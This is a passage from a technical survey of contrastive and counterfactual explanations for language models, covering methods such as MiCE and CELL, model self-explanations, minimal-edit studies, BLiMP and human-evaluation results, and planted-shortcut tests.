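In one RACE passage, Mark goes up in George's small plane and afterwards thanks him for "those two trips". George is puzzled, so Mark explains that it was his first and his last. The predictor answered that Mark had gone up twice, but the correct answer was "only once". With the correct answer as the foil, MiCE replaced "two trips" with "tricks", which removed the joke. The predictor had apparently taken Mark literally. One edit can't establish that it always misreads jokes, but a developer could test it on others.

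When MiCE changed the rating at the end of a film review from 7/10 to 4/10, the predictor switched from "positive" to "negative", although the rest of the review was full of praise. To find out whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. They compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each token with how common the token was in the original reviews. When the foil was "negative", the three tokens with the highest removal ratios were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When it was "positive", "4/10" came first.

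They conclude that the predictor may ignore the text of a review that contains a rating. The counts support only the weaker claim that ratings matter a great deal, since words such as "awful" and "excellent" also rank high among the insertions. The editor may also have contributed to the pattern. It had learned from reviews in which low ratings go with negative labels, so it would tend to add ratings whether or not they were needed to change the prediction. Changing only the rating in many reviews would be a more direct test.

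### What counts as a foil in free text

MiCE needs the predictor's gradients, which the users of many commercial models can't obtain. It also needs a definite foil, whereas a chatbot's reply could have differed in countless ways. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, deal with both problems by defining the foil through a score. If *y* is the reply to the original prompt and *y*′ the reply to the edited one, they look for a small edit for which

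*g*(*x*, *y*, *y*′) ≥ δ

where the user chooses the scoring function *g* and the threshold δ. One of their scores measures how much less helpful *y*′ is than *y*, according to a model trained on people's preferences. Another measures contradiction. It takes an NLI model's probability that *y*′ contradicts *y* and subtracts the probability that *y* contradicts itself, which should be close to zero. The foil is then any reply that contradicts the original.

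In one example, a user asks a Llama model about the worst part of its job. Changing "worst" to "most important" produces an informative answer, which suggests that the word "worst" triggered the model's safety training.

The simpler of two search methods, m-CELL, splits the prompt into *n* pieces. It masks each piece in turn, has T5 fill the gap and sends the new prompt to the model. It keeps the change with the best score, then repeats this on the remaining pieces until the score reaches the threshold. This can take *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 calls to the model, or 210 for 20 pieces and 20,100 for 200. The other method, CELL, has a fixed limit on calls and uses more of them on the edits that look most promising.

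Luss and colleagues tested CELL and m-CELL on 500 short prompts about moral questions. With Llama 3.1 8B and two-word pieces, CELL found a contradictory reply for 71% of prompts and m-CELL for 59%, with edits of about the same size. When they asked Llama to write the edited prompt itself, only 12% to 15% of the resulting replies were contradictory. This comparison favours the search methods because they can try many prompts and keep the best, while Llama had one attempt.

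The contradiction score also depends on an NLI model, and such models have the weaknesses that HANS exposes. If the scoring model treats shared words as a sign of entailment, it will miss a reply that contradicts the original in nearly the same words.

Another difficulty is that the same prompt can produce different replies. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) handles this by comparing averages over many replies. The researchers ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2 and scored the sentiment of each story. The average was negative, but some stories were positive. Removing "horrible" raised the average above zero, although many stories were still negative. So "horrible" explains why the average was negative. If the user had asked what would make very negative stories rare, the explanation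 would have been different, or there might have been none.

### Asking a model to write its own edit

Instead of running a search, a user can ask a chatbot what would have changed its answer. Several studies have tested such edits by having the model answer a question, rewrite the question so that the answer would be the foil, and then answer the rewritten question.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. When the models were simply asked for an edit, the share of edits that produced the foil on MNLI ranged from 23% to 91% depending on the model, but no model exceeded 13% on school mathematics problems. When the researchers asked each model to identify the parts of the problem behind its answer and then change only those, one Mistral model passed 70%, and the other six stayed at 10%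 or below. In one problem, a 70-billion-weight Llama model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model raised the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26.

The last step has to take place in a new conversation because the earlier exchange contains the number the edit was supposed to produce. Leaving that exchange visible raised the success rate on the mathematics problems from 0% to 86% for the same Mistral model with a plain request.

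Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that success depends heavily on model size. On film reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose from 3% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights to 82% for one with 70 billion. On a two-answer version of SNLI, it rose from 22% to 87%. They conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions.

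But a larger model is also better at the task itself. Suppose it turns a scathing review into a glowing one and then labels the new review correctly. To change its answer this way, it needed to know how people write good and bad reviews, but not how it reaches its own decisions. One way to separate these abilities would be to show the edits to a different model. If they changed that model's answers just as often, they would reveal little about the model that wrote them.

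Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the changes fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the label. On average over their models and tasks, this share rose from 40% to 46% when they asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. They say this prompt made the edits less faithful. In their tables, however, the list barely changed the average flip rate, which was 63% with the list, 62% with a plain request and 65% when the model wrote the edit in the same conversation as its original answer.

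### Whether the edits are minimal

A drastic edit would change the answer of almost any competent model, so finding a small one is a better test of whether a model can predict where its own answer changes. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used questions with so few possible inputs that they could find the smallest edit exactly. One question is whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers tested each model on all 1,600 combinations.

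An edit's distance is the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range, averaged over all the features. The excess distance is how much further the model's edit goes than the smallest edit that changes the answer. In an invented example, a house has 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 5,000 square feet, and adding one bathroom would change the model's answer.

| Edit | Bedrooms (1–5) | Bathrooms (1–4) | Floors (1–4) | Area (500–10,000) | Distance |
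|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that works | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.08 |
| Model's own | 5 | 4 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.59 |

The excess distance is 0.51. This kind of edit is common. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. Its edits always changed its answer, but their average excess distance was 0.42 for houses, 0.50 for a question about heart disease and 0.16 for one about income.

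When Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest possible edit, o3's edits worked only about 40% of the time, but the successful ones had an average excess of at most 0.02. Across all seven models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, edits matched the smallest successful one in 2.9% of cases without this instruction and 14.9% with it. More capable models did not clearly do better. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

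o3 could always pick the nearest of four given alternatives, so trouble with arithmetic doesn't explain its failures. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 of the reasoning texts that another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, wrote while choosing its edits. It compared distances correctly but didn't explicitly try to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if the question were about another classifier. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

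### Several edits may work equally well

There may be more than one minimal edit. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it has both a high rating and words of praise. Lowering the rating of a positive review changes the answer, and so does removing the praise. Someone who saw only the first edit might conclude that the classifier doesn't use the text, and someone who saw only the second might conclude that it uses the text as it should.

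If either the rating or the praise were enough on its own for a positive label, the search would have to change both to flip the label. Erasing one word at a time would miss both, because the remaining cue would keep the label positive.

*Why Here and Not There?* (2022) calls the existence of several valid explanations the "Rashomon effect" and notes that it is often unclear which to show. Ross and colleagues found signs of this effect when they compared MiCE's edits with people's. They used 76 film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, all cases where the human edits also changed the predictor's answer. MiCE also changed the answer in all 76, with edits of similar size, but it altered only about 30% of the words that people had altered.

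Goethals and colleagues look for several explanations for each prompt. They mask words or sentences in the prompt, and count a set of these as an explanation if masking the whole set moves the average score past the threshold but masking only part of it does not. Such sets can differ in size, so an explanation is not always the smallest edit. They stopped searching at five explanations per prompt and found between 2.4 and 5.0 on average, depending on the model and task.

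Some of these explanations may be due to chance. In a test with news headlines, masking a word counted as an explanation if fewer than five of the ten articles then generated leaned right. If 60% of a headline's articles lean right in the long run, masking a word that has no effect would still pass this test about 17% of the time. If 80% do, it would pass less than 1% of the time. Generating more articles per word would reduce these errors but take more computation.

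Showing readers several edits at least makes the ambiguity visible. Counting changes over many inputs, as Ross and colleagues did with the ratings, also makes the conclusion depend less on which edit the search happened to find.

### When the correct answer changes too

The edits to the plane story and the film review were informative because the predictor's answer changed when it arguably should not have. Mark had gone up only once in both versions of the story, and the review was still full of praise. But many edits change the correct answer too, and then a sound model and one that uses a shortcut may react in the same way.

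In this example, the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". The original label is entailment and the foil is non-entailment. The table compares three invented edits to the hypothesis.

| Edited hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer from the overlap heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| The actor thanked the judge. | Not entailed | Not entailed |
| The judge paid the actor. | Not entailed | Entailed |
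| The actor compensated the judge. | Entailed | Not entailed |

With "thanked", both kinds of model give the foil, so the edit can't show which kind produced the original answer. A reader would probably still find the explanation sensible, since thanking someone is different from paying them. Swapping the judge and the actor would expose the heuristic, but a search for edits that produce the foil discards the swap. "Compensated" would also expose the heuristic, because the model's answer would change while the meaning stayed roughly the same.

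An editor trained like MiCE's might favour edits like "thanked", because it would learn from labelled pairs in which hypotheses that don't follow usually contain new words with new meanings. A model that writes its own edits is also likely to change the meaning, since that is the obvious way to stop one sentence following from another.

Edits that change the correct answer can also mislead a model during training. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses adding such edits to the training data to teach a model which features matter. If an edit reverses a review's sentiment by changing "outstanding acting" but leaves "fun" in place, "fun" occurs with both labels, and the model treats it as a shortcut even though it is valid evidence.

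A researcher who already suspects a particular shortcut can change it and keep everything else fixed. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes an editor with this restriction. In mathematics problems that contain someone's opinion, the editor only replaces or removes the sentence stating it. For gender edits, it must leave even awkward phrasing alone and may declare an edit impossible. Automatic checks then confirm, for example, that the gender markers match the intended change and that the edited text is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original length.

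Word overlap is harder to isolate because changing it requires changing the words. The nearest equivalent is a paraphrase such as "compensated", and someone has to check that it preserves the meaning. A search for the smallest successful edit would not favour "compensated" over "thanked", since each replaces a single word.

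## Whether naming an alternative improves an explanation

Naming an alternative narrows the question, but this improves an explanation only if the answer is more accurate or more useful than a non-contrastive one. Yin and Neubig compared contrastive and non-contrastive explanations of language models and found that contrast helped. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison on text classifiers and found little difference.

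### Marking the word that settles the grammar

Yin and Neubig first used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one point of grammar. The researchers chose 12 sets in which a rule identifies the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, and used parsing software to find that word. These 12 sets cover five kinds of rule.

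| Rule | Grammatical sentence | Foil | Word that should settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pronoun agrees with the person it refers to | Katherine can't help herself. | himself | Katherine |
| Some verbs need a living agent | Amanda was respected by some waitresses. | picture | respected |
| "This" and "these" agree with their noun | Phillip was lifting this mouse. | mice | this |
| "Ever" fits only certain contexts | Even these trucks have often slowed. | ever | Even |
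| A verb agrees with its subject | A sketch of lights doesn't appear. | don't | sketch |

The scores use the same scale as Ferrando and colleagues' later comparison, where 1 means this word ranks first in the explanation. The table gives the average scores for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion weights.

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
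|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.58 | – | 0.59 | – |

Contrast raised all six averages, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. The random ranking scores well because the sentences are short, so the right word is often one of only two or three candidates. Even so, neither plain gradient method beat the random ranking on either model.

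The scores differ sharply between types of sentence, which the averages don't show. These are some of the scores for gradient times input on GPT-2, with the average distance in tokens between the deciding word and the prediction.

| Choice | Distance | Plain | Contrastive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Verb after its subject | 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
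| Noun after "this" or "these" and an adjective | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 2.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Verb after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Yin and Neubig give detailed results for 11 types of sentence. Contrastive explanations scored lower than plain ones in all four types where the deciding word usually comes just before the prediction, and higher in the other seven. In each of those seven, the plain explanation did worse than a random ranking.

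This is what we would expect if plain gradient times input tends to mark the last word whatever the question. It would then score nearly perfectly when the last word is the right one and poorly otherwise, so the 0.98 in the first row is weak evidence that the plain explanation is better there.

Yin and Neubig conclude that contrast helps most when the evidence is far from the prediction. On GPT-2, the correlation between distance and improvement was 0.84 for gradient times input, 0.73 for the gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure. On GPT-Neo, it was 0.56 for gradient times input, 0.41 for the gradient norm and −0.51 for erasure, so erasure gained less from contrast at longer distances. With 11 or 12 types of sentence, a correlation below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance, so the conclusion depends on the GPT-2 results. The longest average distance was also only four tokens, which is too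 short to show much about evidence several paragraphs back.

### Foils that depend on the same context

If contrastive explanations separate different kinds of evidence, foils that differ from the target in the same way should have similar explanations. To test this, Yin and Neubig used an algorithm to group foils by their explanations. They explained GPT-2's preference for each of 80 common words over each of 10,000 foils, in 500 sentences per target. With two gradient methods, this came to 800 million explanations, which took about 48 hours to compute on eight graphics processors.

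Many of the groups correspond to a distinction in grammar or meaning. For the target "page", one group contained plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "boxes". For "man", one group contained mostly non-human things, such as "fruit", "ship" and "acid". For "black", one group contained colours and another included "Asian", "Italian" and "American". GPT-2 therefore seems to use different context to rule out "green" than to rule out "Italian".

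The explanations within a group suggest what that context is. "Relativity" helped GPT-2 predict "black" rather than another colour, presumably because of black holes, and "dating" helped it predict the adverb "back". When GPT-2 produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, earlier names and pronouns of another gender had often influenced the prediction. This last pattern could help someone find the cause of an error, and no single explanation could have established it.

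Some grouping is inevitable because a foil affects the gradient of the logit difference only through its own row of output weights, so foils with similar rows must have similar explanations. The researchers therefore compared each group with the nearest neighbours of its first word in GPT-2's embeddings. The neighbours of "fruit" were mostly other kinds of produce, both singular and plural, rather than the mixture of objects in the group. This suggests that the groups capture information that the nearest neighbours don't, although grouping the embeddings with the same algorithm would have been a fairer comparison. Some groups are uninformative, such as those shown for "back" and "five", which both consist mainly of very common words such as "the", "to" and "a".

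### Whether people predict the model better

Yin and Neubig also measured simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's output with the help of an explanation. Ten graduate students in machine learning each judged 400 sentences. For each one, they saw the start of the sentence, two possible next words and usually an explanation of GPT-2's choice. They guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred, then said whether the explanation had been useful.

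The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words. Half the pairs, such as "herself" and "himself", came from BLiMP, and the other half, such as "summer" and "winter", were words that GPT-2 often confused. GPT-2 was right in exactly half the sentences, so participants could not do well just by choosing the correct word. The table gives their accuracy and the share of explanations they called useful, both in percent.

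| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Called useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input, plain | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Adding a foil improved accuracy by about 1.5 points with either method. The percentages are consistent with 800 judgements per row, so the improvement is 12 or 13 more correct answers. The judgements were not independent, because each participant saw 40 consecutive sentences with the same pair of words and the same type of explanation. Each row therefore contains about 20 such blocks.

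Yin and Neubig call the improvement significant. Their statistical model, which allows for differences between participants and between word pairs, estimates an effect of 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold. It also estimates that contrast raised accuracy by 2.6 points where GPT-2 was right and lowered it by 1.0 point where GPT-2 was wrong. The raw percentages, averaged over the two methods, moved in the opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.0% where GPT-2 was right and rose from 48.5% to 52.3% where it was wrong. Adjusting for hard word pairs can reverse the sign of a difference, but the reversal means that neither of these two effects is firmly established.

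The sentences that GPT-2 got wrong matter most for finding faults, but participants did about as well on these as they would have by guessing. None of the four types of explanation changed this. The three hardest pairs were "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green", whose words often fit the same sentence. Participants made most of their mistakes where nothing in the sentence favoured either word, so highlighting the input could not help much.

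Contrast improved participants' opinions of the explanations more than it improved participants' accuracy. With erasure, it raised the share of explanations called useful by 18 points and accuracy by 1.5. Participants had some sense of which explanations to trust. With contrastive erasure, they were right 70.5% of the time when they called the explanation useful and 53.7% when they did not.

The task was also easier than the one a developer faces. Participants saw an explanation of the output they were trying to guess, whereas a developer wants to predict what the model will do with new input. Someone could infer from the highlighted words that GPT-2 had predicted "herself" and still not know what it would predict in a new sentence.

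### Classifiers whose explanations hardly changed

Eberle and colleagues asked whether a foil changes the explanation of a classifier's output, and whether people mark different words when given a foil. They used four datasets: two for judging sentiment, one for sorting biographies into five medical occupations, and one for sorting descriptions of animals into eight biological classes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 in three sizes each and computed explanations with relevance propagation and two gradient methods.

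On the sentiment tasks, where only the middle-sized RoBERTa was tested, plain and contrastive relevance scores were almost identical. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 for the words the two versions picked out. This is unsurprising, since with two labels there is only one possible foil.

With more labels, the result depended heavily on the model. The table gives the rank correlation between plain and contrastive scores, where 1 means both put the words in the same order.

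| Task | Size | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five occupations | Small | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Five occupations | Base | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Five occupations | Large | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Eight animal classes | Small | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Eight animal classes | Base | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Eight animal classes | Large | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

Eberle and colleagues call these correlations high, which is fair for RoBERTa but not for T5. Even when the correlation is high, the top-ranked words can differ between the two explanations. In one biography of a nurse, which the researchers picked by hand, RoBERTa's most important word was "worked" in the plain explanation and "abortion" in the contrastive one.

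For the second question, people marked the evidence in 100 of the biographies. Some were asked why the text described the person as, say, a surgeon, and others why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people marked each biography for each of these two versions. When the question named a foil, they marked an average of 4 words instead of 8. In the biography of a surgeon who specialised in the head and neck, people marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil. This is roughly what Lipton's condition would suggest, since a physician also has a medical degree.

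Apart from length, the two sets of human answers were similar. Agreement between people who answered different questions was about as high as between people who answered the same one, with a kappa of 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the occupation. Contrastive human answers were also no closer to the models' contrastive explanations than to their plain ones. The largest overall difference in agreement was 0.06. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

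However, the design could have hidden a difference. To compare a model with people, the researchers kept only as many of the model's top words as the people had marked. This gave both versions of the model's explanation the same length, but the foil had changed the length of the human answers. The plain question may also have been partly contrastive. Its instructions listed all five occupations, so someone explaining why a person is a dentist could already have been ruling out the other four.

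The drop from 8 words to 4 can't be attributed to contrast alone either, because only the instructions for the contrastive question told people to leave out words that suited the other occupation. The researchers also screened the annotators for that question with a trial round and excluded people who agreed too little with the rest.

### Why the two studies differ

Subtracting the foil's scores from the target's can change how the words rank, depending on how the two sets of scores are related. In an invented example, a classifier labels someone a surgeon, and the word "medical" scores 3 for that label while "operated" scores 2.

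| Foil | "Medical" for the foil | "Operated" for the foil | "Medical", contrastive | "Operated", contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a surgeon | −3 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| DJ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Physician | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The ranking of the evidence changes only when the alternative is "physician", because the evidence that had ranked first also supports "physician". The first row resembles a task with two labels, where evidence for one label is evidence against the other.

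The number of labels alone does not explain the results, because RoBERTa's plain and contrastive scores were more alike with eight animal classes than with five occupations. The animal classes were also easier to tell apart, since the largest RoBERTa was 98.8% accurate on them and 89.2% accurate on the occupations. Eberle and colleagues also found that plain and contrastive explanations were more similar when the model was more certain of its label, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 for RoBERTa. If two labels are close in probability, the text probably contains evidence for both, and subtracting the shared evidence changes the explanation.

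Next-word prediction is nearly always like the third row. For example, "barking" and "crying" share the evidence from the word "from". T5 may fall in between. It writes its label as text, so it chooses "nurse" from the whole vocabulary, and the plain score for "nurse" probably includes evidence for writing any occupation. T5 had the lowest correlations of the three models on the occupations, but its architecture also differs from the others.

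Eberle and colleagues reach a similar view. They suggest that contrast is most useful for models that generate text, and that a classifier with hundreds of closely related labels might also give different results. For an NLI model with three labels, contrast should matter when the foil shares much of the target's evidence and make very little difference otherwise.

### What an alignment test rewards

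The BLiMP test measures whether an explanation highlights the word that should determine the model's choice. If the model used a different word, a faithful explanation would score lower for showing it. Suppose a model makes each verb agree with the nearest noun and has to continue "A sketch of a light". It will correctly prefer "doesn't" to "don't", because "light" is singular. A faithful explanation would rank "light" first and score at most ½. An explanation that always ranked the grammatical subject first would score 1, even though the model didn't use "sketch".

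The test therefore works only if the model uses the right evidence, which is what an explanation is supposed to check. The published version of the study partly addresses this by separating the pairs in which GPT-2 preferred the grammatical word from those in which it did not. Contrast improved every method on all three of the study's measures when GPT-2 was right, but the results were mixed when it was wrong. In the latter cases, contrast reduced the average number of words that gradient times input ranked above the deciding word from 1.72 to 1.27, but increased it from 1.30 to 1.71 for erasure. A low rank for the deciding word in these cases could mean that the explanation was poor, or that GPT-2 went wrong because it gave that word too little weight.

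A model can make a correct prediction for the wrong reasons, as the model that matches the nearest noun shows. The evidence chosen as the right reason is also sometimes doubtful. The rule for "Even these trucks have often slowed" treats "even" as the reason to avoid "ever", but "These trucks have ever slowed" is just as ungrammatical. "Ever" is ruled out because no negation or similar word comes before it, and an explanation cannot highlight a missing word.

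Agreement with human answers has the same weakness. No one marked a gendered word in the biographies, but such words were often among the five most important to the models, especially for nurses and surgeons and especially in GPT-2. Eberle and colleagues suggest this may be one reason GPT-2's explanations agreed less with people's. If GPT-2 did use "she" as evidence that someone was a nurse, its explanations scored lower because they correctly showed a fault in the model.

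Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human labels of the evidence. They class the BLiMP test as a test of plausibility. In their own test, they mask the words that an explanation ranks highest and, as in MiCE, use a second model to fill the gaps with text that suits the foil. They start with 10% of the words and mask another 10% at a time until the prediction changes or half the text is masked. They treat an explanation as more faithful if fewer words have to be masked to change the prediction.

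A second model fills the gaps left by deleted words, because deletions can make the input abnormal. Erasing important words from film reviews left between 20% and 81% of them looking abnormal for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma with 2 billion weights. When the second model filled the gaps, at most 11% looked abnormal.

On a Gemma model fine-tuned for the same reviews, the gradient norm needed to mask 32% to 35% of the words on average, compared with 33% to 37% for erasure, 40% to 42% for gradient times input and 44% to 46% for a random ranking. The gradient norm had the lowest contrastive average on GPT-2 in the BLiMP test, so a method's agreement with grammar seems to be a poor guide to its performance on the masking test, although the models and tasks were different. Because all the methods in the masking test were contrastive, it cannot show whether adding a foil makes an explanation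 more faithful. That would require running the same test with non-contrastive versions. When the instruction-tuned model sorted news articles into four topics, no method consistently beat a random ranking.

A more direct check is to plant a shortcut in the training data, as Jacovi and colleagues did with words such as "Indeed".

### Which foil the questioner has in mind

An explanation can be faithful and still not answer the question if it uses the wrong foil. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out the foil when a question doesn't state it. About 200 people, split into four groups, read 15 short scenes. In one scene, Sally opens a window, and someone asks why. The first group chose what the questioner had meant from three options, such as why Sally opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. Of the other three groups, one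 judged which event they expected next before learning what Sally did, one judged which alternative was most similar to what she did, and one judged which could have happened instead.

The last of these judgements correlated most strongly with the choice of foil, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for the earlier expectation. This refines Miller's account, in which the foil is what the questioner had expected. Learning what happened seems to change which alternatives are worth considering. In one version of the scene, Frank wants cooler air, so a reader might first expect him to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural question is why she chose that over the air conditioning.

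Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenes, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two models with 7 billion parameters matched in 6 and 5 scenes, while guessing among the three options would match in 5 on average. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first, so newer systems that reason before answering may infer foils better. The researchers recommend stating the foil when asking a chatbot a why-question.

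Studies of explanations usually choose the foil by a rule. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used the second most probable label, which may not be what the reader expected. Tan and colleagues used a token that would have corrected the error. Such a token exists only if the output is wrong, so their rule can't be applied when a model is right for the wrong reason.

A system can also choose the foil by predicting what the reader is likely to believe. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment comparing predicted foils with random ones and with foils that users entered. According to Besch and Gerstenberg, contrastive explanations help most when they address a misconception the system anticipated. People then make better decisions themselves, which does not require the explanation to be faithful to the model.

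In NLI, the choice of foil could determine whether a reader notices the overlap heuristic. In Jacovi and colleagues' experiment, removing overlap greatly weakened entailment relative to neutral but hardly affected it relative to contradiction. If that result reflects what the model used, a reader who asked why the model predicted entailment rather than contradiction would have seen almost no sign of overlap.

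## Whether explanations reveal that a model used a shortcut

An invented NLI model follows the overlap heuristic exactly. The gap between its logits, "entailment" minus "non-entailment", is 2 when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and −2 otherwise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the model correctly answers "entailment" when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but it wrongly gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The table shows how far the gap falls when we delete one word.

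| Deleted word | "The judge was paid by the actor" | "The actor was paid by the judge" |
|---|---|---|
| "judge" in the premise | 4 | 4 |
| "actor" in the premise | 4 | 4 |
| "paid" in the premise | 4 | 4 |
| Any other word in the premise | 0 | 0 |
| Any word in the hypothesis | 0 | 0 |

The two columns must match because a model that ignores word order gives the same output for both premises, and still does when the same word is deleted from each. The scores are faithful, and they are contrastive because they explain the gap between two labels. But someone who sees only the first column gets no warning that the model ignores word order, because the three highest-scoring words also matter to a sound model.

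The only clue that the model used a shortcut is that "was" and "by" have scores of zero. A sound model should depend on those two words, because without them the first premise becomes "The judge paid the actor". But a reader has to know that zeros are suspicious for these words. Deleting one word at a time might also produce low scores for "was" and "by" in a sound model, if either word is enough to mark the passive.

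Comparing the two columns would reveal the fault, because the scores are unchanged even though the meaning has reversed. But anyone who runs the model on the second premise can already tell from the wrong answer that there is a problem, without an explanation.

### Scores for pairs of words

A list with one score per word cannot directly represent a relation between words, such as word overlap. A second invented model might answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains "judge", "actor" and "paid", regardless of the hypothesis. If its gap is also 2 or −2, its word scores for the first premise are identical to those in the table, even though it uses a different rule.

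Scores for pairs of words can separate the two models. If *g* is the gap between the logits, one way to score the pair of words *i* and *j* is

*I*(*i*, *j*) = *g* − *g*₋ᵢ − *g*₋ⱼ + *g*₋ᵢⱼ

where the subscripts show which words are missing. The score is zero if the effect of deleting one word doesn't depend on whether the other is present.

Let *i* be "judge" in the premise and *j* be "judge" in the hypothesis. For the overlap model, the gap is 2 with both words present, −2 without *i*, 2 without *j*, and 2 without both, since the remaining hypothesis words all still occur in the premise. The pair's score is 2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 4. For the model that ignores the hypothesis, the gap without both is −2 and the score is 0. The overlap model also gets 0 for an unrelated pair, such as "judge" in the premise and "actor" in the hypothesis.

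Pair scores therefore show that a model matches words across the two sentences, but not that this is all it does. The overlap model links the same words whatever their order in the premise, and a sound model should link them too.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring words). They found the spans by treating the word-pair scores as links in a network and running an algorithm that finds closely connected groups. The score for a pair of spans is the average score of the word pairs inside it. Spans could help in the judge example, where a sound model might link "was paid by the actor" with "The actor paid".

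The experiments covered two pretrained models, BERT and BART, on SNLI and a fact-checking dataset, with three ways of computing the scores, for a total of 12 comparisons. Deleting the top-ranked words changed the prediction most often with single words in seven comparisons and with word pairs in the other five. Keeping only the top-ranked words preserved the prediction best with span pairs in seven comparisons. Span pairs were also the most helpful in nine comparisons when a second model had to predict the first one's output, with a gain of up to 7.9 points over no explanation.

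These results provide little evidence about whether the links themselves are right. Sun and colleagues split each pair into separate words for the deletion tests, so an explanation that chose the right words but paired them wrongly would have scored just as well. The second model could also have learned to associate certain highlighting patterns with certain labels, which would help it predict without showing how the first model decides.

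### Planted shortcuts in text

Planting a shortcut gives researchers a known rule to compare the explanation with. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added new tokens to three datasets with two labels each. They planted three kinds of rule:

- The presence of one token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by their order, so that A before B means one label and B before A means the other.

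The researchers added enough such examples to make each dataset 20% larger. The models they trained on the enlarged data learned the planted rule. These models scored at least 99.7% on test examples where only that rule determined the correct answer, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

The table gives results for IMDB film reviews. Each figure is the average share of the planted tokens that a method ranked above every ordinary word. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text in sequence. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

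| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, order | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
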